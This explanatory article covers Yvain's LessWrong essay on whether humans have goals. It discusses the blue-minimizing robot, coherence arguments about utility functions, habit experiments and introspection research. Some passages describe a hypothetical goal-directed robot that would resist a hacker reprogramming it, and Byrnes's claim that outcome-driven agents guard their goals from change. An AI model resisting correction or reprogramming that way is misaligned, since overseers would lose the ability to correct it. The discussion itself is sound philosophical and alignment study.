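# Yvain's "To What Degree Do We Have Goals?" and the claim that human goals are weak

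## The blue-minimizing robot and what it takes to have a goal

Yvain's essay on human motivation, "To What Degree Do We Have Goals?", appeared on 15 July 2011 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Yvain argues that wanting a result explains only a small part of why people act as they do. In Yvain's view, most behaviour comes from reinforcement, the process by which reward makes a behaviour more likely and punishment makes it less likely. The aims that people consciously endorse have only a weak influence.

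Yvain was the pen name of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who later became known for the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. The essay is the tenth of sixteen posts in Yvain's sequence *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, and it depends heavily on the posts around it. The first post describes a thought experiment about a robot. The next five cover reinforcement in animals and people, the discounting of delayed rewards and of effort, the difference between wanting and liking, and the way people weigh gains against losses. Yvain then extends reinforcement from bodily movements to thoughts and discusses the biologist Robert Trivers's theory of self-deception. In the essay itself, Yvain argues that urges are not preferences and explains why we see goals in others. The posts after it apply the same explanation to ourselves, discussing the limits of introspection and the difference between thoughts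 we approve of and thoughts we disown. The last three cover neural networks, eliminativism (the view that beliefs and desires, as we ordinarily speak of them, do not exist) and how a person might bring conflicting tendencies into agreement.

The whole sequence depends on the distinction between behavior-executors and utility-maximizers. A behavior-executor carries out fixed responses to its inputs, whatever the results. A utility-maximizer chooses the action it expects to lead to the outcomes it ranks highest. It ranks outcomes with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for those it prefers. A lawn sprinkler on a timer is a behavior-executor and will run even in the rain, while a gardener who wants a green lawn checks the weather before watering.

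### The robot, the hologram and the lens

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the post that gave the sequence its name, describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. It rolls forward a set distance, sweeps its camera around and computes the average colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the part of the world where the blue appeared, and moves on. The program contains no other instructions. Anyone watching would say that the robot exists to rid the world of blue things, and would start guessing why. It might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells stained with a blue dye, or a government weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms.

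Yvain then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram five metres in front of it. The camera detects no blue as it passes over the projector, so the laser stays off. When the camera reaches the hologram, the laser fires straight through it. The same thing happens every time the robot enters the room. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world would destroy the projector.

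If someone fits a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, the robot fires at yellow objects, because they now register as blue. It does not try to stop the person fitting the lens or correct its aim afterwards, because its program contains no instruction to do either.

Ignorance could explain the robot's failures so far, since a hunter who shoots at a decoy still wants ducks. So Yvain gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence, which cannot read the robot's code and learns about the robot only by observing its behavior. The module concludes, as the onlookers did, that it is on a quest against blue. Yvain teaches it exactly how hologram projectors work, but the laser keeps firing at the hologram. With the lens in place, the module knows that it is shooting yellow things. It is horrified and ashamed, and cannot understand why it no longer has the will to destroy blue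 ones. The machine now contains all the relevant knowledge, but none of it affects what the laser does.

When the robot seeks advice, Yvain pokes fun at some explanations of human failure then current on LessWrong. The fictional wizard Quirinus Quirrell tells it that robots care only about status and pretend to care about blue to impress allies. The economist Robin Hanson finds two agents inside it, one opposed to blue and one to yellow, who might agree to alternate days. Anna Salamon, a writer on rationality, tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and must learn techniques for keeping to their goals. Yvain grants that each explanation holds part of the puzzle, but thinks the basic mistake came earlier, when someone called the machine a blue-minimizer. Its designers may well have had a goal, but they gave the machine only a set of instructions.

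Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, agreed in the comments. He said the robot lacks a model of the world with which to predict the consequences of its choices, so it does not steer events toward any particular outcome once the context changes. Other readers doubted the side module, and one asked whether it could control the robot at all or only observe. Yvain replied that the story was a metaphor for people, and that later posts would treat thoughts and words as by-products of the processes that determine behaviour. Yvain therefore stipulates the module's helplessness to illustrate a claim about people, and it is not evidence for that claim.

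### Yvain's test for a goal

Yvain stated the test most clearly in the comments, using a second machine called Robot-1. Suppose Robot-1 really has the goal of killing terrorists, and a hacker tries to reprogram it to make cars. Robot-1 would do anything it could to stop the hacker, because being reprogrammed would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-zapping robot would not resist in this way, and would leave the inverting lens on even if it had an arm to remove it. Following its program is not its real goal either, because it would not fire at someone who came to rewrite the program, even though the old program would then never run again.

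A goal in Yvain's sense is a preference that keeps guiding action when circumstances change, and that its holder would protect from removal. Yvain later applies a similar test to human desires, using imaginary buttons that would remove a craving for a cookie or a child's wish to become an astronaut. Another commenter proposed much the same standard for people, that X may be a goal if someone can still use "promote value X" to decide what to do in unfamiliar situations, but probably is not if they have rules only for a few common ones.

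One half of the definition is harder to meet than the other. To guard a preference against removal, an agent must know that its preferences can change and recognise the person or drug that would change them. A dog has presumably never thought about its preferences changing, but that alone is a poor reason to conclude that it doesn't want its dinner. The hologram is a fairer test because the system only has to look for another way to get the result when the usual way fails. The robot fails that test too, even if it fully understands projectors.

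### The thermostat objection

The most sustained objection came from a commenter whom others in the thread call Richard. Richard argued that saying the robot has no goal because it merely runs a program is like saying it has no goal because it consists of atoms. In Richard's words, goals are "precisely explained (like rainbows), and not explained away (like kobolds)". Rainbows still exist once optics has explained how they form, whereas a good account of what happens in mines gives us no reason to believe in kobolds, the goblins said to live there.

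Richard's explanation came from control theory, the study of systems that hold some quantity steady. He treated the number of blue objects as the controlled variable and zero as the reference value. The difference between them is the error, which the robot reduces by firing its laser. The robot's goal is to keep the error at zero. Richard argued that the hologram does not refute this, because a control system is still a control system when it meets a disturbance too strong for it.

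A thermostat shows why the surroundings matter to the argument. On a workbench, it looks like a pure stimulus-response device, since warming the sensor flips a switch and cooling it flips the switch back. In a house, it keeps a room at a constant temperature. Putting a candle next to the sensor makes the rest of the room colder, which would baffle an observer who didn't know about the thermostat and tried to work out how the candle cooled the room. Richard thought that behaviourists made this sort of error with animals. He favoured perceptual control theory, which describes organisms as layered control systems that act to keep their perceptions near internal set points.

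Yvain answered that nothing in the robot's program corresponds to the number of blue objects. Another commenter, who was sympathetic to Richard's theory, had a similar doubt, since the program has instructions to scan and shoot but none to notice an excess of blue and get rid of it. Yvain added that if the robot's goal were to minimize its perception of blue, it would shoot its own camera once and then stand still. The sympathetic commenter was unimpressed by this last point, because many human goals would also be easier to meet by blinding oneself to the problem, yet people mostly keep working on the problem itself.

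Partway through the exchange, Yvain conceded that the robot has goals if a goal is whatever a control system or a conditioned animal tends towards. Yvain agreed that the thesis should then be, more exactly, that these goals depend on context and are not reflective. In ordinary rooms, the robot's supposed goal and its program give the same predictions of its behavior. In unusual rooms the predictions differ, much as those of Newton's and Einstein's mechanics do at the extremes.

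The two kept arguing about whether the robot is a control system or a plain stimulus-response device, but their larger disagreement, which the concession didn't settle, was about which notion of a goal is worth having. Richard found the reflective notion too large and fuzzy for a science of living things, which he thought should begin with effects that anyone can reproduce. Yvain wanted the notion that philosophers use, and complained that the examples offered for perceptual control theory were all simple motor tasks, unlike choosing a candidate or taking more heroin. Richard also distinguished people from the robot. On this theory, human control systems form a hierarchy less than a dozen levels deep in which higher levels set the targets of lower ones, and people can think about their goals and change how they pursue them. The thermostat objection therefore restores the robot's goal, but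 it doesn't show how much human behaviour is guided by goals of the stronger, reflective kind.

### A utility function for anything

There is also a purely formal way to credit the robot with a goal. Write *h* for everything that the robot has registered and done up to a given moment, and π(*h*) for the action that its program then prescribes: fire if the latest picture is blue enough, move on if it is not. Now give a number to each complete history of the robot's existence:

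U(history) = 1 if the robot's action equals π(*h*) at every moment, and U(history) = 0 otherwise.

The robot as built scores 1 in the empty room, in the room with the hologram, and with the lens on. No other behaviour could score higher, so the robot maximizes U. The same reasoning works if π is the behaviour of a thermostat or a falling stone, so each of them also maximizes a utility function.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based an argument on a construction of this kind in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Shah's version scores single steps, with U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the program would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the steps works for a machine that runs forever, but it can fail for a machine that can destroy itself. If the robot faces a blue-tinted mirror, firing earns one point but destroys the robot, while holding fire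 forfeits one point and leaves many more to collect. The robot that fires therefore no longer has the highest total. Scoring each history as a whole avoids the problem.

Coherence arguments hold that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes act against its own preferences. Some readers had concluded from these arguments that any sufficiently intelligent agent must pursue goals, and Shah disputed that inference. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his reply to two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The *Comment* accepts this logic but holds that Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from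 the research group AI Impacts, also accepts the first premise, noting that an agent with any history could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

Shah left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which disputes Shah's wider conclusion, uses the term for things like behaving similarly across situations and accruing resources. Behaving similarly across situations is close to Yvain's requirement that a preference survive a change of context.

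Yvain had rejected utility functions tailored to fit a robot's behavior seven years before Shah's post. Yvain calls it "overfitting a curve" to say that the robot wants to minimize whatever its current visual system represents as blue, except in the case of holograms. A curve with enough adjustable parts can pass through every point on a graph and still be useless for predicting the next one. The function U is an extreme case, because nobody can write it down without first knowing the program, and anyone who knows the program can already predict the robot without U. By contrast, "Robot-1 wants to kill terrorists" is far shorter than any list of Robot-1's movements and lets us predict what will happen when the hacker arrives.

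Readers of the original post ran into overfitting without any mathematics, as each revision of the robot's proposed goal brought it closer to a copy of the program. One suggested that the robot at least prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Someone pointed out that with the blue-tinted mirror, the robot would shoot itself and lose its power to shoot. A defender answered that a destroyed robot sees no blue either, so the preference still stood. But if the camera were indestructible and the gun were not, the robot would still fire, and would then see blue without a weapon. The preference might then be to see blue and *try* to shoot. Yet the robot would also fire if the shot were going to wreck the code that makes it try, and at this point the commenter gave up describing it in terms of goals.

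Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a harder case: a robot that behaves exactly like Yvain's but has a utility function. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when it shoots, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot is a utility-maximizer by the definitions above, because it picks the action it expects to turn out best. Yet it would fire at the hologram for ever, expecting success each time, and it would ignore the hacker, because its grid contains no hackers. Outward behaviour therefore does not show whether a robot is maximizing utility, and a utility-maximizer can still lack a goal in Yvain's sense if its model of the world is too crude. Wei Dai asked what such a robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid. One reply was that it wants to avoid seeing blue. Another was that it wants fewer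 blue cells according to its current model, a rule that probably matches no coherent ranking of outcomes in the real world.

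## Urges, approved goals and how weakly goals move us

Yvain's essay begins with a dispute over an earlier post, which had ended by asking who cares what unconscious minds think, given that only conscious minds can be rational and moral. Many readers, including Robin Hanson, objected that this was biased against the unconscious and thought the fair solution was a compromise between the two sides. Yvain still refuses to compromise, while joking that the conscious mind is writing the refusal and naturally takes its own side.

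The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A bargain needs a partner with preferences, who can value an offer and keep to the terms.
2. A preference steers its holder towards the same outcome when circumstances change.
3. Unconscious urges do not steer anyone in this way. They depend on what is in front of the person and on past reward.
4. The unconscious is therefore no more fit to bargain with than the weather.

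Yvain's example is a tornado. Offering it sham villages to flatten in exchange for sparing real towns would be pointless, because a tornado doesn't want to flatten villages. That would be true even if some weather pattern always drove tornadoes towards towns, because regularly producing a result is different from wanting it. Yvain doesn't conclude that people should suppress every urge. Fire services now allow controlled burns, not out of fairness to the fire, but because unburnt fuel feeds larger fires later.

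### The cookie and the astronaut

The third premise rests on a thought experiment. Yvain is on a diet and feels tempted by a cookie. If no cookie were in sight, Yvain would feel no urge to press a red button that teleported one from the shop into Yvain's stomach. Yvain would not hesitate to press a green button that removed the urge to eat cookies, even though it would mean eating fewer of them. If someone took the cookie away and distracted Yvain until Yvain forgot the temptation, Yvain would not be upset later.

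Yvain contrasts the urge to eat a cookie with little Timmy's wish to become an astronaut. Timmy would press a button that made him an astronaut, but he would avoid one that removed the wish, because then he would never become one. He would be angry if someone distracted him until he had missed the deadline for applying to astronaut school. Yvain concludes that the cookie urge is only a tendency, a disposition to act in a certain way in a certain situation. Timmy's aim is an approved goal, one he consciously endorses as his own, and such goals "behave to some degree as genuine preferences".

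The red button is a slightly unfair test, because a cookie that appears directly in the stomach can't be tasted. Someone who craved the taste of cookies everywhere and always wouldn't press the button either. Timmy might also ignore a button that added "astronaut" to his list of past jobs without sending him into space.

One commenter would refuse to press the green button if it removed a desire for peace on earth, but would gladly press it to remove a desire for heroin and would consider the problem solved. Another asked why addicts then find it so hard to check themselves into rehab, the closest thing in real life to the green button. The reply was that rehab means a long time without the drug and probably a loss of social standing, while the benefit comes much later and so motivates them only weakly. This explains the addict's reluctance without assuming that the craving acts to preserve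 itself. It also shows that willingness to press the button depends heavily on the button having no such drawbacks.

Timmy's anger is weaker evidence. A commenter pointed out that a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine built only to make as many paperclips as possible, would not get angry if a supernova destroyed some of its factories. On this view, human anger is a signal to other people and shows only that the person consciously holds the goal. But Timmy would probably also ask when he could next apply, whereas few dieters go looking for a cookie they had forgotten.

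### Objections to the premises

Another reader doubted that desires divide neatly into endorsed and disowned ones. This reader never welcomed the urge to punch a rival bidder on eBay, but the desire to browse TV Tropes, a website about storytelling conventions, was unwelcome before a job interview and acceptable afterwards. Endorsement can therefore change with the situation while the desire stays the same, which is a problem for an argument that treats endorsed desires as the stable ones.

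One commenter said that bargaining with parts of their own mind had worked where other methods had failed, though they had sometimes broken the deal and got away with it. A critic replied that these parts make bad trading partners because they cannot make long or complex plans and want different things at different times. Yvain could accept that the bargains worked but deny that any part of the mind was agreeing to them. A person who allows themselves an hour of television after an hour of study may just be rewarding the study, as a trainer rewards a dog.

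A more damaging objection concerned morality. Philosophers sometimes build an ethical theory and then find that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Most people find this repellent, so the theorist revises the theory. The commenter who gave this example thought that conscious ethics is an imperfect model of unconscious moral judgements, and that people often accept the unconscious judgement in the end. If so, someone who ignored their unconscious judgements would lose much of the evidence for their own moral principles.

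The same commenter argued that there is no single unconscious, only many processes that may be conscious at one moment and not at the next. Yvain agreed that the terminology was poor and that "ego syntonic" and "ego dystonic", the psychiatric terms for desires a person endorses or disowns, were probably better. This concession weakens the third premise, because a disowned desire can still be stable. For example, a woman who is ashamed of her ambition may pursue it for forty years.

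### Why approval is weak

Yvain thinks that even approved goals have little influence on behaviour. The essay's example is someone who believes that helping others is the most important thing in life but gives much less than half their income to charity. A later post in the sequence explains this by distinguishing wanting (being motivated to do something), liking (enjoying it) and approving (endorsing it).

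Wanting, liking and approving can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. A heroin addict may want and like heroin without approving of it. One of Yvain's friends no longer enjoys coffee or gets any boost from it, but still feels she has to have it when she gets up, so she wants it without liking or approving of it. Yvain likes reading non-fiction and approves of it, but can rarely find the motivation to start. When people complain that a goal is hard to achieve, they usually mean that they approve of it but do not want it enough.

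Yvain argues that approval mildly reinforces behavior, because doing what we approve of improves our self-image. This reward is enough to make us move an arm or say a sentence, since these acts take almost no effort and no other reward or punishment competes. Learning Swahili takes hours of study, and the effort acts as a punishment that outweighs the small reward, so the would-be student gives up while still sincerely approving of the plan.

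A goal we approve of can still win out over an urge indirectly, through easy acts that make giving in harder or more embarrassing later. Announcing "Today I shall begin learning Swahili" takes no effort, but the speaker will look stupid if they don't then study. A compulsive shopper freezes her credit cards in a block of ice so that she has to wait before she can spend. One commenter warned that telling friends about a goal may make people less likely to pursue it. Another suspected that this applies to vague announcements such as "I will become a writer", and that a promise to write this evening would work better.

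Yvain's account of approval also undermines the button tests. Pressing a button takes no effort and has no history of reward, so approval alone should decide whether someone presses it. Yvain says the same about a future in which people could reprogram themselves at the push of a button. A dieter who disapproves of a craving would then press the green button however strong or stable the craving was. So the tests can identify which desires people endorse, but they can't show that the other desires aren't preferences.

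In *Urges vs. Goals*, Anna Salamon (2012) drew a similar distinction between concrete emotional pulls and the aims people state when they plan. She noted that nobody has an urge to take the car for an oil change, so a person who lived by urges alone would soon have a broken car. She also warned that poor follow-through doesn't show that an ideal is fake. People are as bad at researching hospitals for their own health as for their parents', and nobody infers that they don't care about surviving. A critic of her post thought she exaggerated the gap, arguing that if goals had so little power, most people would live by urges alone, since few practise techniques for attaching urges to their goals. The critic suggested that willpower is limited and that people use it on the goals that matter most.

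### Habits in the laboratory

If past reward explains most behaviour, a well-practised action should persist for a while after its reward has become worthless. Psychologists test this with outcome devaluation, in which they train an animal or a person to act for a reward, spoil the reward, and see whether the action continues. They give no rewards during the final test, so that participants cannot learn from new results. They call the action goal-directed if it stops and a habit if it continues, as the blue-minimizing robot keeps firing at the hologram.

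Rats that have learned to press a lever for food press less once they are full of that food or it has made them ill. Rats trained for much longer keep pressing. When de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, looked for the same effect in people, they knew of only one experiment that had found it, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009). In that experiment, 31 people pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they had had enough. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

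De Wit and colleagues tried five times to create habits through long training and failed each time. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists, with either two or 33 training trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74 per cent, against 2 per cent for the other, and longer training made no significant difference. The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group averaged 8,642 key presses and the one-day group 1,897, but both cut back on the unwanted snack by similar amounts.

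Both groups still pressed for that snack to some extent, and researchers disagree about why. Two later teams also found that longer training made no difference. Most of their participants barely changed their behaviour after eating their fill, and the teams inferred that a single day was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that earned money, then announced that one of the two would now lose money. Most of the 107 people they analysed responded as goal-directed agents would, whether they had trained for one day or three. Those who kept pressing for the losing item tended not to have come to see it as unpleasant, which suggests that they had misunderstood the announcement. The team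 found a similar link in the two earlier studies' data.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, kept the reward the same but made pressing a key a worse way to earn it than waiting. During training, a key press earned coins 60 per cent of the time and waiting earned nothing. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60 per cent of the time, but waiting earned them 90 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, people went from 0.90 presses per second to 0.38 for their most practised response, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for a response with a quarter of the practice. Extra practice made no reliable difference in any of the three experiments, which had 50, 57 and 147 participants.

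Old responses reappear when people have very little time to think. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained two groups, of 29 and 28 people, on a game in which players contact organisations by phone or by bicycle. Each person completed 1,440 trials over six days. For the second group, half of the organisations then switched to the other method. With only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, players answered correctly on about 64 per cent of the switched trials, compared with 89 per cent of the unchanged ones. The gap narrowed when they had more time. The first group instead learned that one reward had lost its value and that they should stop responding for it. Even at the shortest preparation times, they held back on about 83 per cent of the trials with that reward. They were probably just too slow on some of these trials, since they also failed to respond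 on about 21 per cent of the trials where the reward had kept its value.

Some evidence points the other way. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, used a phone game and found that longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. But the more engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. De Wit and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room. They caution that their own training may have been too short, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit.

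Overall, the experiments suggest that people are less like the blue-minimizing robot than Yvain implies. People who hear that gold now costs money stop pressing before they lose any, so past reward alone cannot explain the change. Yvain could reply that the thought of losing money is itself a punishment, since the sequence extends reinforcement to thoughts. But that makes the theory hard to distinguish from the ordinary view that people act for the results they expect.

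The experiments provide much less evidence about approved goals. A dieter who reaches for a cookie, but would stop if it turned out to be mouldy, is goal-directed in the psychologists' sense and is still giving in to an urge. None of the tasks made people choose between what they approved of and what they wanted, so they don't measure how strongly approval influences behaviour.

### Byrnes's Approval Reward

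Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives approval a much larger role in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025). He describes the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of built-in rewards, such as one for eating when hungry, and calls one of them Approval Reward. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. A person who is with Zoe feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems unhappy. The effect then spreads to situations where Zoe is absent and the person imagines what she would think.

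Byrnes thinks the desires we endorse are roughly the ones our friends and idols would admire if they could see inside our heads. He thinks the other built-in rewards mostly produce urges. Since both come from reward on his account, he rejects the common idea that urges come from human nature and endorsed desires come from reason.

Yvain also treated approval as reinforcement, but thought it too mild to get anyone through a Swahili course. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward probably acts thousands of times a day and drives most long-term plans. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never been a doctor, so the rewards of being one cannot have trained her to study. Byrnes thinks she studies because she is proud of the plan now. Someone saving for a car likewise enjoys telling friends about it, or imagining telling them, and this outweighs the unpleasantness of going without.

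Part of the disagreement is about what to count as approval. Yvain treats the fear of looking stupid in front of friends as a separate and stronger force, which people can use to support a goal they approve of by announcing it. Byrnes counts both self-approval and the opinion of friends, real or imagined, as approval, so it is a stronger force in his account. His case rests mostly on everyday examples, and the brain cells he thinks are responsible are hypothetical. However, one reader reported that after replacing the imagined judge with a fictional character of their own choosing, they began to feel proud of acting in their own interest, which had almost never happened before.

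Byrnes's account also changes how to read the astronaut test. Yvain's Timmy protects his wish because without it he would never become an astronaut. Byrnes expects this reasoning from an agent that cares only about outcomes. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep wanting that until cancer is cured. But people usually find it normal and good for their aims to change over the years. Approval Reward gives them no particular reason to preserve a desire, because their friends and idols may well admire someone who outgrows it. Byrnes allows some exceptions, since a person who hopes to impress somebody in the future has a reason to keep that hope, and our aims influence whom we admire, which can make those aims slightly harder to change.

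If Byrnes is right, Timmy might refuse the button because it would seem like brainwashing, yet lose interest in space by fifteen without minding, because the slower change would seem like growing up. He would still press the button that made him an astronaut today, and would still be angry about a missed application for as long as he wanted to go. His goal would survive changes in his circumstances, but Yvain's definition of a goal requires him to guard it against changes in himself, which he would not do.

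## Why we see goals in others and in ourselves

People naturally explain behaviour by goals, which is odd if goals have so little influence on it. In the second half of the essay, Yvain suggests that they do this because assuming a goal is a shortcut for predicting systems too complex to work out from their parts.

The computer opponent in the strategy game *Civilization IV* is one such system. Its program may run to millions of lines, and Yvain could not calculate its next move by hand even with the full code. But Yvain can predict its moves quite well by assuming it wants to win. Capturing cities helps a player win, so the computer will probably attack an undefended city on its border. If Yvain builds an army of mostly mounted units, the computer will probably train pikemen to fight them.

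The same goes for people. Nobody could predict what Barack Obama, then the US president, would do tomorrow by tracing every signal in his brain. But most people could guess that he would try to get re-elected, help his party and his country, promote his ideals, eat well and see his family. They could also be confident that he would not drop a nuclear bomb on Toronto, because that would defeat his aims.

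The shortcut even works for things without minds. A doctor who can't remember every reflex that controls the heart will rarely be far wrong in assuming that it does whatever helps it pump blood. The shortcut is less reliable for evolution. People often imagine that evolution works for the good of the species, and are confused when the results don't fit. The heart, evolution and the computer opponent are all behavior-executors. Assuming a goal predicts their behavior correctly only when their fixed responses happen to serve that goal. The blue-minimizing robot's responses stop serving the goal of minimizing blue when it meets a hologram.

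One commenter suggested that "has goals" is a model we use when something plays too well for us to follow. A player who notices that the computer keeps making the same mistake will predict it better from that mistake than by assuming it wants to win. Another commenter doubted that we predict people by working out what would maximize their utility, since that calculation is hopeless too. On this view, people can cooperate because they follow rules simple enough for others to anticipate. A driver can expect other cars to stop at a red light without knowing where anyone is going. Likewise, our confidence that Obama won't bomb Toronto may come as much from knowing that presidents don't bomb allies as from any calculation about his aims.

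### Guessing at our own reasons

Yvain ends the essay by asking whether we use this shortcut on ourselves. If we do, we will expect to act as utility-maximizers and be baffled when we don't, as the robot was. Yvain argues in the next post, *The limits of introspection*, that we do use it on ourselves, drawing on evidence from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their actions by judging which causes would be plausible, not by observing the mental process that led to them. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

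In one of the experiments they reviewed, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill and been told it would cause palpitations, trembling and other symptoms that shocks produce. The experimenters expected this group to blame the pill for the symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. The group took four times as much current as the others. When asked why, a typical participant said he had built radios as a teenager and this had probably got him used to shocks. Only three of the 12 said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. When the experimenter explained the theory, most found it interesting and thought it probably applied to other people.

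In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum, but most people didn't think of it. Maier then casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned his hint. Maier had first given some of them a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of these people said that it had helped and that the real hint had not.

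In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words before answering a series of questions. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the eight pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box. Outsiders who only read about the experiment then judged which pairs would affect which answers.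 Their guesses resembled the students' own reports, and both were slightly negatively correlated with the real effects.

Yvain relies heavily on this resemblance. If people explain their own choices no better than strangers do, both are probably guessing in the same way. Yvain concludes that our own apparent goals come from "the same machinery that infers goals and preferences in others". *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* reports a similar philosophical view, that self-knowledge may draw on the same resources we use to interpret other people.

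### Problems with the evidence

A reader of Yvain's post found that the original published article on the shock experiment doesn't report how participants explained their tolerance. The figure of three in 12 comes from unpublished interviews, which Nisbett and Wilson describe only briefly. The reader also pointed out that an average difference between two groups doesn't show that the pill affected everyone who took it. Perhaps it affected only the three who noticed, and the other nine were right to deny it.

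That extreme case is unlikely, because if nine people took the normal amount of current, the other three would have had to take 13 times as much to bring the average up to four times normal. But the pill could easily have affected, say, seven people, and then most of the denials would have been correct.

The same criticism applies to the word pairs. Since the pairs only doubled the frequency of the intended answers, about half of the students who said "Tide" after learning "ocean–moon" would probably have said it anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may have been a good explanation. Nisbett and Wilson tried to allow for this by estimating how many people each pair had influenced to give the intended answer, and dividing the number who reported an influence by that estimate. Accurate reports would give a figure near 100 per cent, but the figures ranged from 0 to 244 per cent. For some answers,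 many more people reported an influence than the pair had probably affected. The figures are imprecise, however, because an increase of ten percentage points among 81 students amounts to eight people at most.

The stockings avoid this problem, because no difference in quality could explain a preference among identical pairs. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study tests whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection is about the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she picked the last pair because it felt smoothest, without knowing why it felt that way.

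Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected to treating the outsiders' matching guesses as evidence that people lack access to their own minds, because guesses can also match when both groups are right. In an experiment that Yvain doesn't discuss, participants read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor, then said how details such as her looks, her academic record and a spilled cup of coffee had affected their opinion of her. For her intelligence, their reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and outsiders' predictions at 0.98. For three other judgements, including how much they liked her, the participants' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly.

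Nisbett and Wilson argued that the participants had no advantage over the outsiders even when they were right. But each correlation compared group averages for only five details, and averages would hide any individual who understood their own unusual reactions. A reanalysis of this experiment found clear evidence that people did have access to their mental processes.

Yvain's argument requires that goals themselves are guesses, which none of these experiments tested. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than any observer about their own sensations, emotions and plans, and that they may know whether they were pursuing a particular intention. A shopper who is wrong about why she chose the right-hand stockings can still know that she came in to buy stockings.

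### Later tests of introspection

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people should count as aware of an influence only if they report it more accurately than informed observers could. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison across five studies with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers estimated how much each feature had actually influenced the choices by fitting statistical models to them.

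They calculated the correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers saw all of someone's choices and earned more for accurate answers, but their average correlation was lower than that of the people who made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The team also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. On average they guessed 0.44, and the senior academics guessed 0.32.

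These results contradict Yvain's claim that people explain their behaviour no better than outside observers, at least for deliberate choices between clearly described options. They don't overturn the older experiments, which tested influences that hardly anyone would suspect. Morris and colleagues displayed every feature in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They suggest testing next whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues.

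Farber (2026), in a student thesis on food choices, found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 people correctly named the feature that had influenced their choices most, and guessing at random among the nine features would give about 11 per cent. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed around 100 to measure an individual's weights accurately, so some of the mismatches may be measurement error.

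People can sometimes report what influenced their choices even when the influence was irrational. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants chose between colours using sources whose reliability they knew. Some sources were useless because they were right only half the time, but participants still leaned towards the colours these sources favoured. They admitted this when asked, and reported a stronger influence when more of the useless sources had supported their choice. Nisbett and Wilson had reasoned that people who knew about such biases would correct them. These participants knew about their bias and did not correct it, although doing so would not have made them much more accurate.

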